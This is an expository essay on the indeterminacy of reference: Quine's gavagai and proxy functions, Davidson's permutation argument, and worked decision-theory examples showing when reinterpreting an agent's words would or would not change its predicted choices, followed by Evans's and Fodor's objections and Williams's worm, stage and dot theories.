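# When swapping what an agent's words refer to would change what the agent does

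## What is a proxy function, and what did Quine and Davidson claim for it?

A proxy function is a rule that systematically replaces each thing with another. It was the main tool that W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, the best-known defenders of the indeterminacy of reference, used to argue for that thesis. The thesis is that many different assignments of things to a speaker's words fit everything the speaker says, or would say, equally well, and that nothing else makes one of these assignments the right one. Quine came to proxy functions through a different and more famous example, about a rabbit.

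### The field linguist and "gavagai"

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating, without an interpreter, the language of a people no outsider has had contact with. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. The linguist also has to guess which local signs mean yes and no, for instance by repeating the speaker's own remarks back to him and seeing which response comes up more regularly.

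Quine called what the linguist learns this way the stimulus meaning of the sentence. It consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent. He used "stimulation" to mean an event at the sense organs, such as a changing pattern of light on the eye. The rabbit itself is not the stimulation, since a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

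Even if testing shows that "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", the two match only as whole sentences, and it does not follow that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, which are parts still joined to the rest of the rabbit. (Quine had two further candidates, the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and the universal rabbithood.) Wherever there is a rabbit to see, there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, so the speaker would answer yes and no in the same situations whether his word applied to rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts.

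Pointing cannot settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "Is there one gavagai here or two?" might help, but the linguist must first translate the local individuating terms (the words for "same", "one" and "another", and the plural). A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate those terms differently too, so that the speakers' answers still fit.

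Any practical linguist will take the word to refer to rabbits. In a later passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine traced this preference to an unspoken maxim that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform, and moves as a whole against its background. He thought the maxim was a sensible working habit, but held that the choice of "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" had no objective basis.

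### Exchanging the objects

In the rabbit case Quine relied on compensating adjustments elsewhere in the language without spelling them out. Proxy functions give a recipe for them.

A reference scheme assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. A predicate is an expression such as "is foggy", which is true of some things and not of others; a relational predicate such as "is larger than" gets a set of ordered pairs. A proxy function is a one-to-one map *f* that replaces each object *x* with a proxy, the object *f*(*x*), so no two objects share a proxy. The examples in Kemp (2017), *Is Everything a Set?*, include the function that adds one to every integer and the function that takes each physical object to its complement, which is all of space-time except that object.

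Applying *f* throughout the old reference scheme gives a new one. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and a predicate that was true of certain objects is now true of their proxies. This is called a compensated permutation because the changes to names and predicates cancel out, so each sentence keeps its truth value.

Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, works through a small example from the philosopher Robert Kirk. The proxy function *f* maps London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself.

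| Expression | Standard scheme | Exchanged scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Mount Everest |
| "Mount Everest" | Mount Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | true of *x* when *x* is foggy | true of *x* when the object whose proxy is *x* is foggy |

The entry for "is foggy" uses the inverse of *f*, written *f*⁻¹, which takes each proxy back to the object it replaced, so *f*⁻¹(Mount Everest) is London. Under both schemes, a sentence made of a name and a predicate is true when the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to. Under the exchanged scheme, the calculation for "London is foggy" runs as follows.

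1. "London" refers to *f*(London), which is Mount Everest.
2. So the sentence is true exactly when "is foggy" is true of Mount Everest.
3. "Is foggy" is true of Mount Everest exactly when *f*⁻¹(Mount Everest) is foggy.
4. *f*⁻¹(Mount Everest) is London, so the sentence is true exactly when London is foggy.

If London and San Francisco are the only foggy places one morning, the standard scheme puts both in the set for "is foggy", while the exchanged scheme, in which "London" refers to Mount Everest, puts Mount Everest and San Francisco there. "London is foggy" is true under both schemes. When the fog lifts from London, Mount Everest drops out of the second set and the sentence becomes false under both schemes, whatever the weather on the mountain. The same holds for relations. Under the exchanged scheme, "The Moon is larger than London" is about London and Mount Everest, in that order, but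 the reassigned "is larger than" is true of that pair because the Moon is larger than London.

All this depends on reinterpreting the predicate along with the name. If an interpreter reassigns "London" to Mount Everest but doesn't reinterpret "is foggy", then "London is foggy" is true when Mount Everest is foggy, and the interpretation will often give it the wrong truth value. A scheme like this, which reinterprets only some words, is a partial permutation. *Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) gives a similar case in which "Asa" refers to Beth while "runs" keeps its usual interpretation, so "Asa runs" is true when Beth runs. Anyone who observes when speakers accept the sentence can rule out that interpretation.

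Sentences without names need a slightly different argument. "Something is foggy" is true under the standard scheme when at least one object is foggy. Under the exchanged scheme, it is true when there is at least one object *y* such that *f*⁻¹(*y*) is foggy. If some object *x* is foggy, then *f*(*x*) is such a *y*, because *f*⁻¹ maps *f*(*x*) back to *x*. Conversely, if there is such a *y*, then *f*⁻¹(*y*) is a foggy object. So the sentence is true under one scheme exactly when it is true under the other.

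Because a proxy function gives distinct objects distinct proxies, *f*(*x*) is identical to *f*(*y*) only when *x* is identical to *y*. "Is identical to" and the number words can therefore keep their ordinary meanings. For example, if exactly two places are foggy, exactly two objects satisfy the reassigned predicate. "Not" and "and" also keep their meanings, because they work on the truth values of the sentences they apply to.

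A reinterpretation must do more than preserve the truth values that sentences actually have. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) illustrates this with "It's raining", which speakers accept on some occasions and not on others. An adequate interpretation has to give each sentence the right truth condition, meaning the circumstances in which it is true. Nimtz credits Hilary Putnam with the solution, which is to make the swap in every possible situation. In each situation, a name now refers to the proxy of what it originally referred to there, and the predicates change to match. Every sentence then keeps its truth value in every situation, so it keeps its truth condition.

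### Why the evidence survives, according to Quine

Quine recognised two kinds of evidence for a translation. One is the stimulations that prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence or dissent from it. The other is the logical links between sentences, which also show up in assent and dissent. If speakers accept a compound sentence exactly when they accept both of its parts, the linguist can translate the joining word as "and". If adding a word turns sentences speakers accept into sentences they reject, the word expresses negation.

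In *Pursuit of Truth*, the late book from which Reynolds quotes the definition of a proxy function, Quine claimed that the exchange disturbs neither kind of link, because "We leave all the sentences as they were, letter for letter, merely reinterpreting." A Londoner who sees fog through the window and says "London is foggy" has learned to say those words when seeing that sort of scene. An interpreter who decides that the name refers to Mount Everest doesn't change the words, the scene or the Londoner's training. On this account, the logical links also stay the same. For example, the inference from "London is foggy" to "Something is foggy" preserves truth under both interpretations.

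The claim rests on Quine's view that stimulation prompts people to accept or reject whole sentences, not single words. According to Kemp, it follows that two meanings differ only if the difference affects behaviour, namely which sentences people assent to or dissent from. Words bear on this evidence only through the sentences that contain them, so exchanging the objects the words refer to leaves the evidence unchanged. Reynolds denies this, partly because a speaker could come to doubt that Mount Everest exists while still seeing fog in London.

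### Davidson's Permutation Principle

Davidson reached the same conclusion from a theory of how people understand language. He wanted a finite set of axioms that would give the truth condition of every sentence in a language, including sentences nobody has uttered yet. In Williams's toy version, one axiom is that "Asa" refers to Asa, and another is that a name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence when the thing named runs. Together they imply that "Asa runs" is true when Asa runs.

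Reference reduces how much a learner has to memorise in such a theory. Ten names and ten predicates make a hundred simple sentences. A learner could memorise a truth condition for each sentence, or memorise twenty facts about the names and predicates and derive the truth conditions from those. Once the language contains "something" and "everything", the first method fails even in principle, because the truth of "Something runs" may depend on a runner who has no name.

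Davidson called reference a "theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". He compared it to the unobserved objects and forces of physics, which scientists posit to organise what they observe and test only by their observable consequences. An interpreter likewise tests a theory of truth by the truth conditions it implies, and has no separate way to check the theory's axioms about names.

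If so, two theories with different axioms and the same truth conditions are equally good. In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman calls the assumption Davidson thought he needed here the Permutation Principle. According to this principle, if a theory of truth fits all the relevant evidence an interpreter has or could obtain, so does any theory made from it by a permutation. This is a stronger claim than the algebra in the London example supports, because the algebra shows only that truth conditions stay the same, while the principle adds that nothing else counts in favour of one theory over another. Jackman rejects that addition, arguing that a theory of truth must also help to make psychological sense of the speaker.

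### No fact of the matter

As Nimtz stresses, Quine and Davidson denied that there is any fact of the matter about what names refer to and what predicates are true of. This is stronger than the claim that "London" refers to one definite thing, perhaps London or perhaps Mount Everest, and that we could never find out which. Quine at first wrote of the "inscrutability" of reference and later conceded that "indeterminacy" would have been the better word. The thesis does not rest on vagueness or ambiguity, and it covers English as much as the language of the imagined jungle. Quine still accepted, as a triviality within one's own language, that "London" refers to London.

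Nimtz breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that only facts about how speakers use their language determine what their words mean and refer to. The second is that those facts are compatible with indefinitely many reference schemes. The proxy function supports only the second. Someone who believes that a causal connection between a city and the use of its name helps fix the name's reference, in addition to patterns of assent, can accept the whole calculation about fog and still reject the conclusion. To reach the conclusion, Davidson added the claim that if an interpreter cannot settle something about a speaker's words on empirical grounds, it is not an empirical feature of those words.

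### Rabbits again

The gavagai readings and the permutations are different constructions, though writers often conflate them and Quine used both to support indeterminacy. A single rabbit has many undetached parts, so no one-to-one map takes each rabbit to its undetached parts. This is also why the translator in the rabbit story has to reinterpret the individuating terms separately. An ear and a foot of one rabbit are two different undetached parts, yet the speaker will agree that they belong to "the same gavagai", so the translator must give the word that had looked like "same" another meaning. A compensated permutation leaves the meaning of "same" unchanged.

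According to Nimtz, Quine all but abandoned the older procedure in favour of proxy functions, which avoid the sophisticated objections raised against it. Some critics doubt on grammatical grounds that a translator could use the rabbit-part reading throughout a whole language. The proof that truth conditions stay fixed therefore covers only the compensated permutations. For "undetached rabbit part", somebody would still have to produce the adjustments and show that they work.

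Quine and Davidson argued from the evidence for translation, which is what a speaker would accept or reject, and when. But people who accept "London is foggy" also postpone flights, pack coats or take the train, and an interpreter who takes "London" to refer to Mount Everest still has to explain those actions. Jackman points out that Davidson treated a theory of truth as one part of a larger theory that includes a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. If an exchange of objects doesn't change what someone would assent to, could it still change what they would choose, and under what conditions?

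## Why does a fully compensated permutation leave every choice unchanged?

Decision theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its desires as utilities, which are numbers measuring how much the agent wants each outcome. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A compensated permutation preserves the truth condition of every sentence. So if probabilities and utilities depend on a sentence only through its truth condition, the permutation can't change them, and therefore can't change the agent's choice. Davidson supplied a framework for this argument, although he built it for another purpose.

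### Davidson's unified theory

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, sketched a larger theory of the kind Jackman describes, in an essay first published in 1980.

Davidson started from a problem that decision theorists had already solved. We can observe which of two bets a person prefers, but the preference depends on how likely he thinks the outcomes are and how much he values them, and we can't observe either. If we knew one, we could work out the other. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to find, from simple preferences alone, a proposition that the person considers exactly as probable as its negation. Bets on that proposition give us a scale for measuring how much he values everything else, and from those values we can work out his other probabilities.

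Ramsey's method assumes we know which bets the person is choosing between. In an experiment, the subject really chooses between sentences describing the options, and the experimenter assumes he knows what they mean to the subject. Davidson noted that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. He wanted to work out what a person believes, wants and means at the same time, using as evidence the person's preferences for one sentence to be true rather than another. He thought an interpreter could detect these preferences without yet knowing what the sentences mean.

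To get from preferences to numbers, Davidson adapted a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which propositions have both probabilities and desirabilities (another word for utilities). Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences. The central axiom covers any two sentences *s* and *t* that the agent is certain are not both true, as long as he gives "*s* or *t*" some probability:

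des(*s* or *t*) = *w* × des(*s*) + (1 − *w*) × des(*t*), where *w* = prob(*s*) / [prob(*s*) + prob(*t*)]

In words, the desirability of "*s* or *t*" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability.

In Davidson's example, an agent believes that if he bets one dollar, he will win five dollars if the next card is a club and nothing otherwise. "The agent bets one dollar" can be true together with either "The next card is a club" or its negation, so its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those two combinations, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Suppose winning is worth 5 to him, losing is worth −1, and he thinks the chance of a club is 1/4. Then betting has a desirability of (1/4 × 5) + (3/4 × −1) = 0.5, and he will bet if not betting is worth 0.

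The axiom also lets an interpreter work backwards from desirabilities to probabilities. Following Jeffrey, Davidson gave every logical truth a desirability of 0, since an agent is indifferent to the truth of a tautology. For any sentence the agent cares about, it follows that:

prob(*s*) = 1 / (1 − des(*s*)/des(not *s*))

If *s* has a desirability of 3 and its negation −1, the agent must think *s* has a probability of 1/4.

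To use these formulas, the interpreter must recognise the agent's words for "not", "and" and "or". Davidson showed that the pattern of preferences is enough to identify one connective, "not both", which is enough to define all the others. At this stage the interpreter has, in principle, a probability and a desirability for every sentence, but hasn't yet interpreted any complete sentence. The interpreter works out names and predicates later, by looking at what causes the agent's attitudes. If the agent gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready.

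The numbers behind the agent's preferences are therefore in place before anyone assigns an object to a name.

### From truth conditions to choices

If one interpreter works out a standard reference scheme for the agent's language, and another applies a proxy function to every name and predicate in it, both must predict the same choices. To see why, we can model the agent as considering several possible situations, each with a probability and a value.

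1. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the situations in which it is true.
2. Its desirability is the average value of those situations, weighted by their probabilities. This follows from applying Davidson's axiom repeatedly.
3. Both numbers therefore depend on the sentence only through its truth condition.
4. The compensated permutation leaves every truth condition as it was.
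5. So every sentence has the same probability and desirability under both schemes, including sentences that describe the agent's options, such as "I take the train".
6. Under both schemes, "I take the train" is true when the agent takes the train. Both interpreters therefore expect the same movements from an agent who decides to make that sentence true.

In Davidson's theory, to act is to choose to make a sentence true. An interpreter could therefore get all the numbers right and still predict the wrong behaviour by supposing that "I take the train" is true when the agent stays at home.

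The argument does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. A more cautious agent, who always avoids the option with the worst possible outcome, would also choose the same way under both schemes, because the possible outcomes and their values are the same.

Even an agent swayed by wording gives us no way to separate the two schemes, because the permutation doesn't alter the wording of any sentence. Davidson assumed a more rational agent, for whom logically equivalent sentences are equally desirable, but real people can respond differently to sentences with the same truth condition. Patients may accept an operation when a doctor mentions a 90 per cent chance of survival and refuse it when the doctor mentions a 10 per cent chance of death, but they hear the same words whichever scheme the interpreter uses.

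### A rabbit, a fox and two burrows

Suppose a rabbit and a fox are each hiding in one of two burrows. The agent thinks the rabbit is in the left burrow with probability 0.7 and the fox is in the right burrow with probability 0.9. It has time to dig up one burrow, and will catch whatever is inside. It wants the rabbit, so catching the rabbit is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Digging left has an expected utility of 0.7 and digging right 0.3, so the agent digs left.

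Let the proxy function *f* swap the rabbit and the fox and map everything else, including the agent and the burrows, to itself. "The rabbit" and "the fox" work as names here, so "the rabbit" now refers to the fox. The predicate "is in the left burrow" is now true of the fox when the rabbit is in the left burrow, and the verb "catch" is now true of the agent and the fox when the agent catches the rabbit. "The rabbit is in the left burrow" therefore still has a probability of 0.7, and "I catch the rabbit" is still true exactly when the agent catches the rabbit.

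The outcome is different if the interpreter reassigns "the rabbit" to the fox only in the agent's goal. The verb "catch" and all the words in the agent's beliefs about where the animals are keep their ordinary meanings. The goal is then to catch the fox, which is probably on the right.

| Scheme | "I catch the rabbit" is true when | Digging left | Digging right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the agent catches the rabbit | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
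| Rabbit and fox exchanged throughout | the agent catches the rabbit | 0.7 | 0.3 | left |
| Only the word in the goal reassigned | the agent catches the fox | 0.1 | 0.9 | right |

Not every partial permutation changes the predicted choice. Suppose the interpreter swaps the two names in both the beliefs and the goal, but keeps the predicates and the agent's probability for each sentence the same. The interpreter now thinks the agent wants the fox and is 70 per cent sure that the fox is on the left. The interpreter therefore still predicts that the agent will dig left, because the mistake about what the agent wants cancels the mistake about what it believes. Davidson allowed this general kind of trade-off, holding that an interpreter can, within limits, change the meanings he attributes to a person's words if he also changes the beliefs he attributes to compensate.

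The interpreter soon reaches those limits in the burrow case. If the agent digs left, pulls out the rabbit and goes home content, it is hard to argue that it wanted the fox. A compensated permutation avoids this problem because it doesn't change the circumstances in which the agent's beliefs are true and its goals are fulfilled.

### Why the exchange must work in every possible situation

An agent deciding where to dig has to consider situations that may not be actual. An interpretation may therefore give every sentence its actual truth value and still predict the wrong choices.

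Suppose the rabbit is in the left burrow and the fox is in the right. An interpreter swaps the two names and takes "is in the left burrow" to apply to things in the right burrow, and vice versa. All four simple sentences about the animals' locations keep their actual truth values. For instance, "The rabbit is in the left burrow" is still true because the fox is in the right burrow. But the sentence now has the wrong truth condition. If the animals' positions are independent, the agent's probabilities are as follows.

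| Rabbit | Fox | Probability | "The rabbit is in the left burrow", standard scheme | Same sentence, rival scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.07 | true | false |
| left | right | 0.63 | true | true |
| right | left | 0.03 | false | false |
| right | right | 0.27 | false | true |

The sentence has a probability of 0.7 under the standard scheme and 0.9 under the rival. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that costs £8 and pays £10 if the sentence is true. The ticket is worth £7 on average under the standard scheme, so the agent should turn it down, but £9 under the rival, so the agent should buy it.

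A scheme that depends on how people are related has the same weakness. Williams describes a theory in which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, and "runs" is true of anyone who is the best friend of someone who runs. He notes that this gives "Asa runs" the right truth condition only if Asa has a best friend. It also fails if Asa and Carl have the same best friend, because "Asa runs" could then be true when Carl runs and Asa doesn't. A proxy function avoids both problems, since every object has a proxy and no two objects share one.

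In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) carried out the exchange world by world, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. He began with an interpretation that gives each predicate an intension, a rule fixing what the predicate applies to in each world. He proved that if, in at least one world, some predicate applies to some things and not to others, then there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world.

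Putnam's best-known example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat". If a world contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" applies there to cherries and "mat" to trees. If it contains a cat on a mat but no such cherry, both words apply to their usual objects. In the remaining worlds, he chose objects that make the sentence false. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. This device protects only one sentence, whereas an agent has beliefs and desires involving many, which is why the general theorem matters. (Reynolds has a reply to Putnam's device that turns on new evidence.)

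Putnam's theorem needs a small correction. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* reports a counterexample by Ed Keenan, in which there are only two objects and the only predicate means "is identical to". Any permutation of the two objects gives that predicate the same pairs as before, and no other relation makes the same sentences true, so there is no rival scheme. Barr proves that Putnam's claim does hold when there are infinitely many objects. Keenan's example doesn't affect the argument about choice, because it doesn't show that a permutation can change a truth value.

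Natural languages also contain words that are neither names nor predicates, such as "quickly" when an agent wants to dig quickly, or "might" when it wants to avoid what might happen. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) credits Bob Hale and Crispin Wright with developing Putnam's proof, including for languages that can generalise about properties as well as objects. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2008) gives a more general proof, which treats an adverb such as "fast" as a function that turns the meaning of "runs" into the meaning of "runs fast". Under the exchanged scheme, "fast" turns the exchanged meaning of "runs" into the exchanged meaning of "runs fast". The proof shows that the new meanings still combine correctly and that the meanings of whole sentences stay unchanged.

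The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that extending the exchange to other possible worlds creates a problem. If the interpreter uses one permutation for all possible objects, a name can refer to something that doesn't exist. For example, "the rabbit" would still refer to the fox in a world where the fox was never born. If the interpreter uses a different permutation in each world, a name will refer to different things in different worlds, but most philosophers think an ordinary name refers to the same thing in all of them.

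Williams doubts that either consequence refutes the permutation argument. The evidence that names keep their reference across worlds comes largely from the truth conditions of sentences such as "Aristotle could have died at birth", and the exchanged scheme gets those truth conditions right. McGee's point may make the exchanged scheme less attractive, but it doesn't affect what the agent should do, because expected utility depends only on truth conditions.

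### The premises behind the result

The compensated permutation changes no choice the agent makes or would make. This result depends on four premises.

The first is that the interpreter adjusts every word, including the verbs in the agent's goals and the words that describe its options. In the burrow example, reassigning a single word in the goal reversed the choice. But the interpreter can use different permutations on different occasions. Williams constructs a scheme in which "London" refers to London on one occasion and Paris on another. Every sentence keeps its truth condition on each occasion because all the other words switch at the same time.

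The second premise is that the map *f* belongs to the interpreter and plays no part in the agent's beliefs. In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams supposes that every city has a unique twin, and considers a theory in which "London" refers to London's twin. From this theory, an interpreter derives that "London is burning" is true if and only if the city whose twin is London's twin is burning. To conclude that this city is London, the interpreter has to add that no other city has the same twin. The interpreter knows this, having chosen the map, but someone who thought about London by way of its twin might not. If he suspected that Paris was the twin of both London and Rome, news of a fire in "the city whose twin is Paris" might send him to the wrong place.

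Williams compares this with a problem that John Foster raised for Davidson. Suppose an interpreter takes "is burning" to mean "is burning and Fermat's last theorem is true". Since the theorem could not have been false, "London is burning" is still true in the same situations. Yet someone who doubts the theorem would pay less for a bet on the fire and the theorem together than for a bet on the fire alone. A popular response accepts only truth conditions that an interpreter can derive by following the structure of the sentence, without extra steps. Williams points out that this also rules out the extra step from London's twin back to London, so Davidson can't give this response to Foster and keep the permutation argument in its usual form. That is a problem for Davidson's account of meaning, but the argument about choice needs only the agent's probabilities for ordinary situations, such as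 London being on fire, and these don't involve the map.

The third premise is that the interpreter adjusts new words the same way as old ones. Suppose the agent starts calling the fox "Vicky" and now wants to catch Vicky. It will dig on the right, where the fox probably is. An interpreter who has already exchanged the rabbit and the fox might still assign "Vicky" to the fox. But under the exchanged scheme, "catch" is true of the agent and the fox when the agent catches the *rabbit*, so this interpreter will wrongly expect the agent to dig on the left. "Vicky is the fox" will also be false, because "the fox" refers to the rabbit. To avoid both errors, the interpreter has to assign "Vicky" to the rabbit, the fox's proxy.

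The fourth premise is that the reading, the interpreter's account of what the agent's words or goals are about, only describes the agent. If an interpreter writes in a notebook that "the rabbit" refers to the fox, the note doesn't affect the agent, which still digs where it would have dug anyway. Someone who used the notebook to build or instruct another agent might get a different result, because they would have to connect the words to animals and burrows again.

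## Is "undetached rabbit part" a permutation of "rabbit" at all?

As it stands, "undetached rabbit part" is not a permutation of "rabbit". A rabbit has many undetached parts and many momentary stages, so the proof about one-to-one exchanges doesn't cover either reading.

Richard (1997) nonetheless speaks of "permuting" a reference scheme for German so that the word for "cat" applies to undetached cat parts. The word for "runs" then applies to undetached parts of things that run, and the phrase for "is identical to" applies to any two parts of the same object. Under this scheme, "A cat runs" is true when some undetached cat part is an undetached part of something that runs. Richard observes that this happens exactly when a cat runs. Other sentences are harder to handle this way.

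### Where parts can stand in for wholes

Suppose a language has words only for whole animals, and no two animals overlap. Every undetached part then belongs to exactly one thing that the speakers can talk about. Let *g* be the rule that takes each part to the animal it belongs to. An interpreter can use *g* to reinterpret the whole language.

1. The name of an animal now refers to some part of that animal, and it doesn't matter which.
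2. A predicate that was true of an animal is now true of all its parts. "Is asleep" is true of a part *y* when *g*(*y*) is asleep.
3. "Is the same as" is now true of *y* and *z* when *g*(*y*) and *g*(*z*) are the same animal.

Every sentence keeps its truth value, although *g* maps many parts to one animal. Suppose a hutch contains two rabbits, Flopsy and Mopsy, and only Flopsy is asleep. "Some rabbit is asleep" is true because Flopsy's nose, for instance, belongs to a sleeping animal. "Exactly one rabbit is asleep" is true because every part of a sleeping rabbit in the hutch counts as "the same" as Flopsy's nose.

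Quine relied on adjustments like the third one. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's adjustment for rabbit stages, which translates the local construction as "are stages of the same animal" instead of "are the same".

The method fails once the language also has words for parts. The tip of an ear belongs to an ear, a head and a rabbit, so there is no single whole for a rule *g* to map it to. A proxy function avoids this problem because its inverse, *f*⁻¹, always leads back to the original object. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor base well-known objections to Quine on sentences where this difference matters.

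### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Evans asked what "white" applies to if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. He considered three answers, which Williams sets out as a trilemma in *Gavagai again* (2007). The test cases are a brown rabbit with one white foot and an ordinary white house.

| "White" applies to | Brown rabbit with a white foot | White house |
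|---|---|---|
| all and only white things | wrongly counts as a white rabbit | counts as a white house |
| all and only parts of white rabbits | doesn't count as a white rabbit | wrongly doesn't count as a white house |
| all and only parts of white things | wrongly counts as a white rabbit | counts as a white house |

On the first proposal, the white foot satisfies "white rabbit" because it is a white thing and an undetached rabbit part. The second proposal excludes the foot, because the foot isn't part of a white rabbit, but it also excludes every part of every house. The third allows parts of houses again, but the problem with the foot returns, because a toe on that foot is part of a white thing, the foot.

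Fodor's objection in *The Elm and the Expert* uses the nouns "rabbit" and "ear". Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear. But suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to undetached parts of ears. Then both words apply to a rabbit's ear, because it is a part of the rabbit and, trivially, a part of itself. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is therefore true on this reading, though no competent speaker would accept it. Williams thinks the objection is strong because any set of objects assigned to "ear" on the part reading seems bound to include some rabbit parts.

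Fodor thought the same argument worked against rabbit stages. A rabbit and its ears exist at the same time, so a slice of time that includes one normally includes the other. Richard replies that this shows only that a momentary stage of an ear is *part of* a momentary stage of a rabbit. Being part of a rabbit stage doesn't make the ear stage a rabbit stage, just as being part of a car doesn't make a carburettor a car.

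### A rabbit that died running

Evans had a different argument against stages, based on tense. If "rabbit" applies to momentary stages, the interpreter needs an account of "was running". The natural proposal is that a stage satisfies "was running" when some earlier stage of the same animal satisfies "running". Suppose a fox kills a rabbit in mid-stride, so the rabbit's last stage is a running one. "A rabbit was running" is true afterwards. But that rabbit has no later stage to satisfy "was running", so the sentence may be false on the proposed account.

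Richard answers that Evans overlooked an ambiguity, which also occurs in "The president was a Republican". That sentence can mean that today's president used to be a Republican, or that whoever was president at some earlier time was a Republican then. "A rabbit was running" has two similar readings under the stage interpretation:

- A rabbit stage that exists now has an earlier stage of the same rabbit that runs.
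- At some earlier time, there is a rabbit stage that runs.

The dead rabbit makes the second reading true. The interpreter can get this reading just by applying the past tense to the whole sentence "a rabbit is running" instead of to the verb alone. Williams credits Crispin Wright with essentially the same reply, in a chapter that also appeared in 1997, and finds it convincing.

None of this shows that the stage or part readings work for a whole language. Evans admitted that he had tried only some plausible proposals, and gave no assurance that a better one wouldn't vindicate Quine. Quine never attempted a general proof. As Williams complains, nobody in the debate had written down the rival interpretations in detail.

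### Worms, stages and dots

Williams wrote them down, borrowing from metaphysicians who disagree about how things last through time. Some hold that a rabbit is a space-time worm, extended in time as it is in space, with a different part existing at each moment of its life. Others, notably Ted Sider and Katherine Hawley, hold that a rabbit is a single momentary stage, which lasts only in the sense that there are suitably related stages, called its *temporal counterparts*, before and after it. Williams turned both views into theories of what sentences mean, and added a third for undetached parts.

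**Worm theory**, following Josh Parsons, divides predicates into two sorts. Words such as "rabbit" and "chair" apply to a thing throughout its existence, so they apply to whole worms. Words such as "running" and "green" can apply to a thing at one time and not at another, so they apply to stages. "Flopsy is running" is true at a given time if Flopsy's stage at that time is in the set assigned to "running".

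In stage theory, both "rabbit" and "running" apply to stages. "Flopsy was running" is true of the present Flopsy stage if that stage has an earlier temporal counterpart to which "running" applies.

In **dot theory**, "rabbit" applies to every point-like part of a rabbit at a moment. Besides temporal counterparts, a dot has *positional counterparts*, which are normally the other dots in the same rabbit at the same time. A rabbit with a white tail and a brown nose is white in one place and brown in another because each of its dots has a white counterpart at the tail and a brown one at the nose. Quine's candidates included larger parts, such as ears and feet. Williams thinks an interpreter could cover these by combining dot theory with elements of worm theory, but he doesn't work out the details.

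| | Worm theory | Stage theory | Dot theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" applies to | a rabbit's whole life | each momentary stage of a rabbit | each point-like part of a rabbit stage |
| "There's a rabbit" is true when | a rabbit worm is partly present | a rabbit stage is present | an undetached part of a rabbit is present |
| Counterparts needed for | possibilities (optional) | possibilities and times | possibilities, times and places |

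The last row is a rough measure of how much each reading has to assume. All three theories use counterparts, an idea from David Lewis, to explain what might have happened. On his view, "Flopsy might have been white" is true if something sufficiently similar to Flopsy is white in another possible world. Worm theory could explain possibility another way, but stage theory needs temporal counterparts, and dot theory needs both temporal and positional ones.

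Williams assumes that worms, stages and dots all exist. All three exist on Quine's view of physical objects, since he counted the contents of any region of space-time, however scattered, as an object. Someone who denies that all three exist can dismiss some readings. If only simple particles exist, for example, then there are no worms for "rabbit" to apply to, and only some version of dot theory can make "There's a rabbit" true. But a philosopher who adds to the list of what exists, by believing in rabbits that are wholly present at every moment of their lives as well as in worms and stages, still has to explain why "rabbit" applies to those rabbits and not to the worms or stages.

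### How context picks out the whole

An interpreter can answer Evans by using positional counterparts. "White" applies to a dot when that dot and its positional counterparts together have a white outer surface. In a conversation about rabbits, the counterparts of a dot in a brown rabbit's white foot are all the other dots in the rabbit. Together they have a mostly brown surface, so "white" does not apply to the dot and the animal is not a white rabbit. In a conversation about feet, the dot's counterparts are the other dots in the foot, so "white" does apply. The same rule gives the correct result for white houses.

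Context therefore determines which whole a part should lead back to, as *g* did in the language without words for parts. The drawback is that almost every predicate now applies to different things in different conversations, even when nothing has changed colour.

Williams argues that the other theories already have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that was already millions of years old. In stage theory, the statue and the clay share their present stage, so they are now the same thing. But the statue is 35 years old and the clay is far older. Sider solves this by recognising two relations between stages. When we talk about the statue, the counterparts of the present stage go back only as far as the sculpting, and when we talk about the clay, they go back millions of years. So "is exactly 35 years old" is true of the stage when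 we are talking about the statue, but false of it when we are talking about the clay.

Worm theory has a similar problem if someone creates the clay and the statue together and later destroys them together, because they are then the same worm. Yet it seems that the clay could have existed without ever being a statue, while the statue could not. Lewis again held that context determines which counterparts matter.

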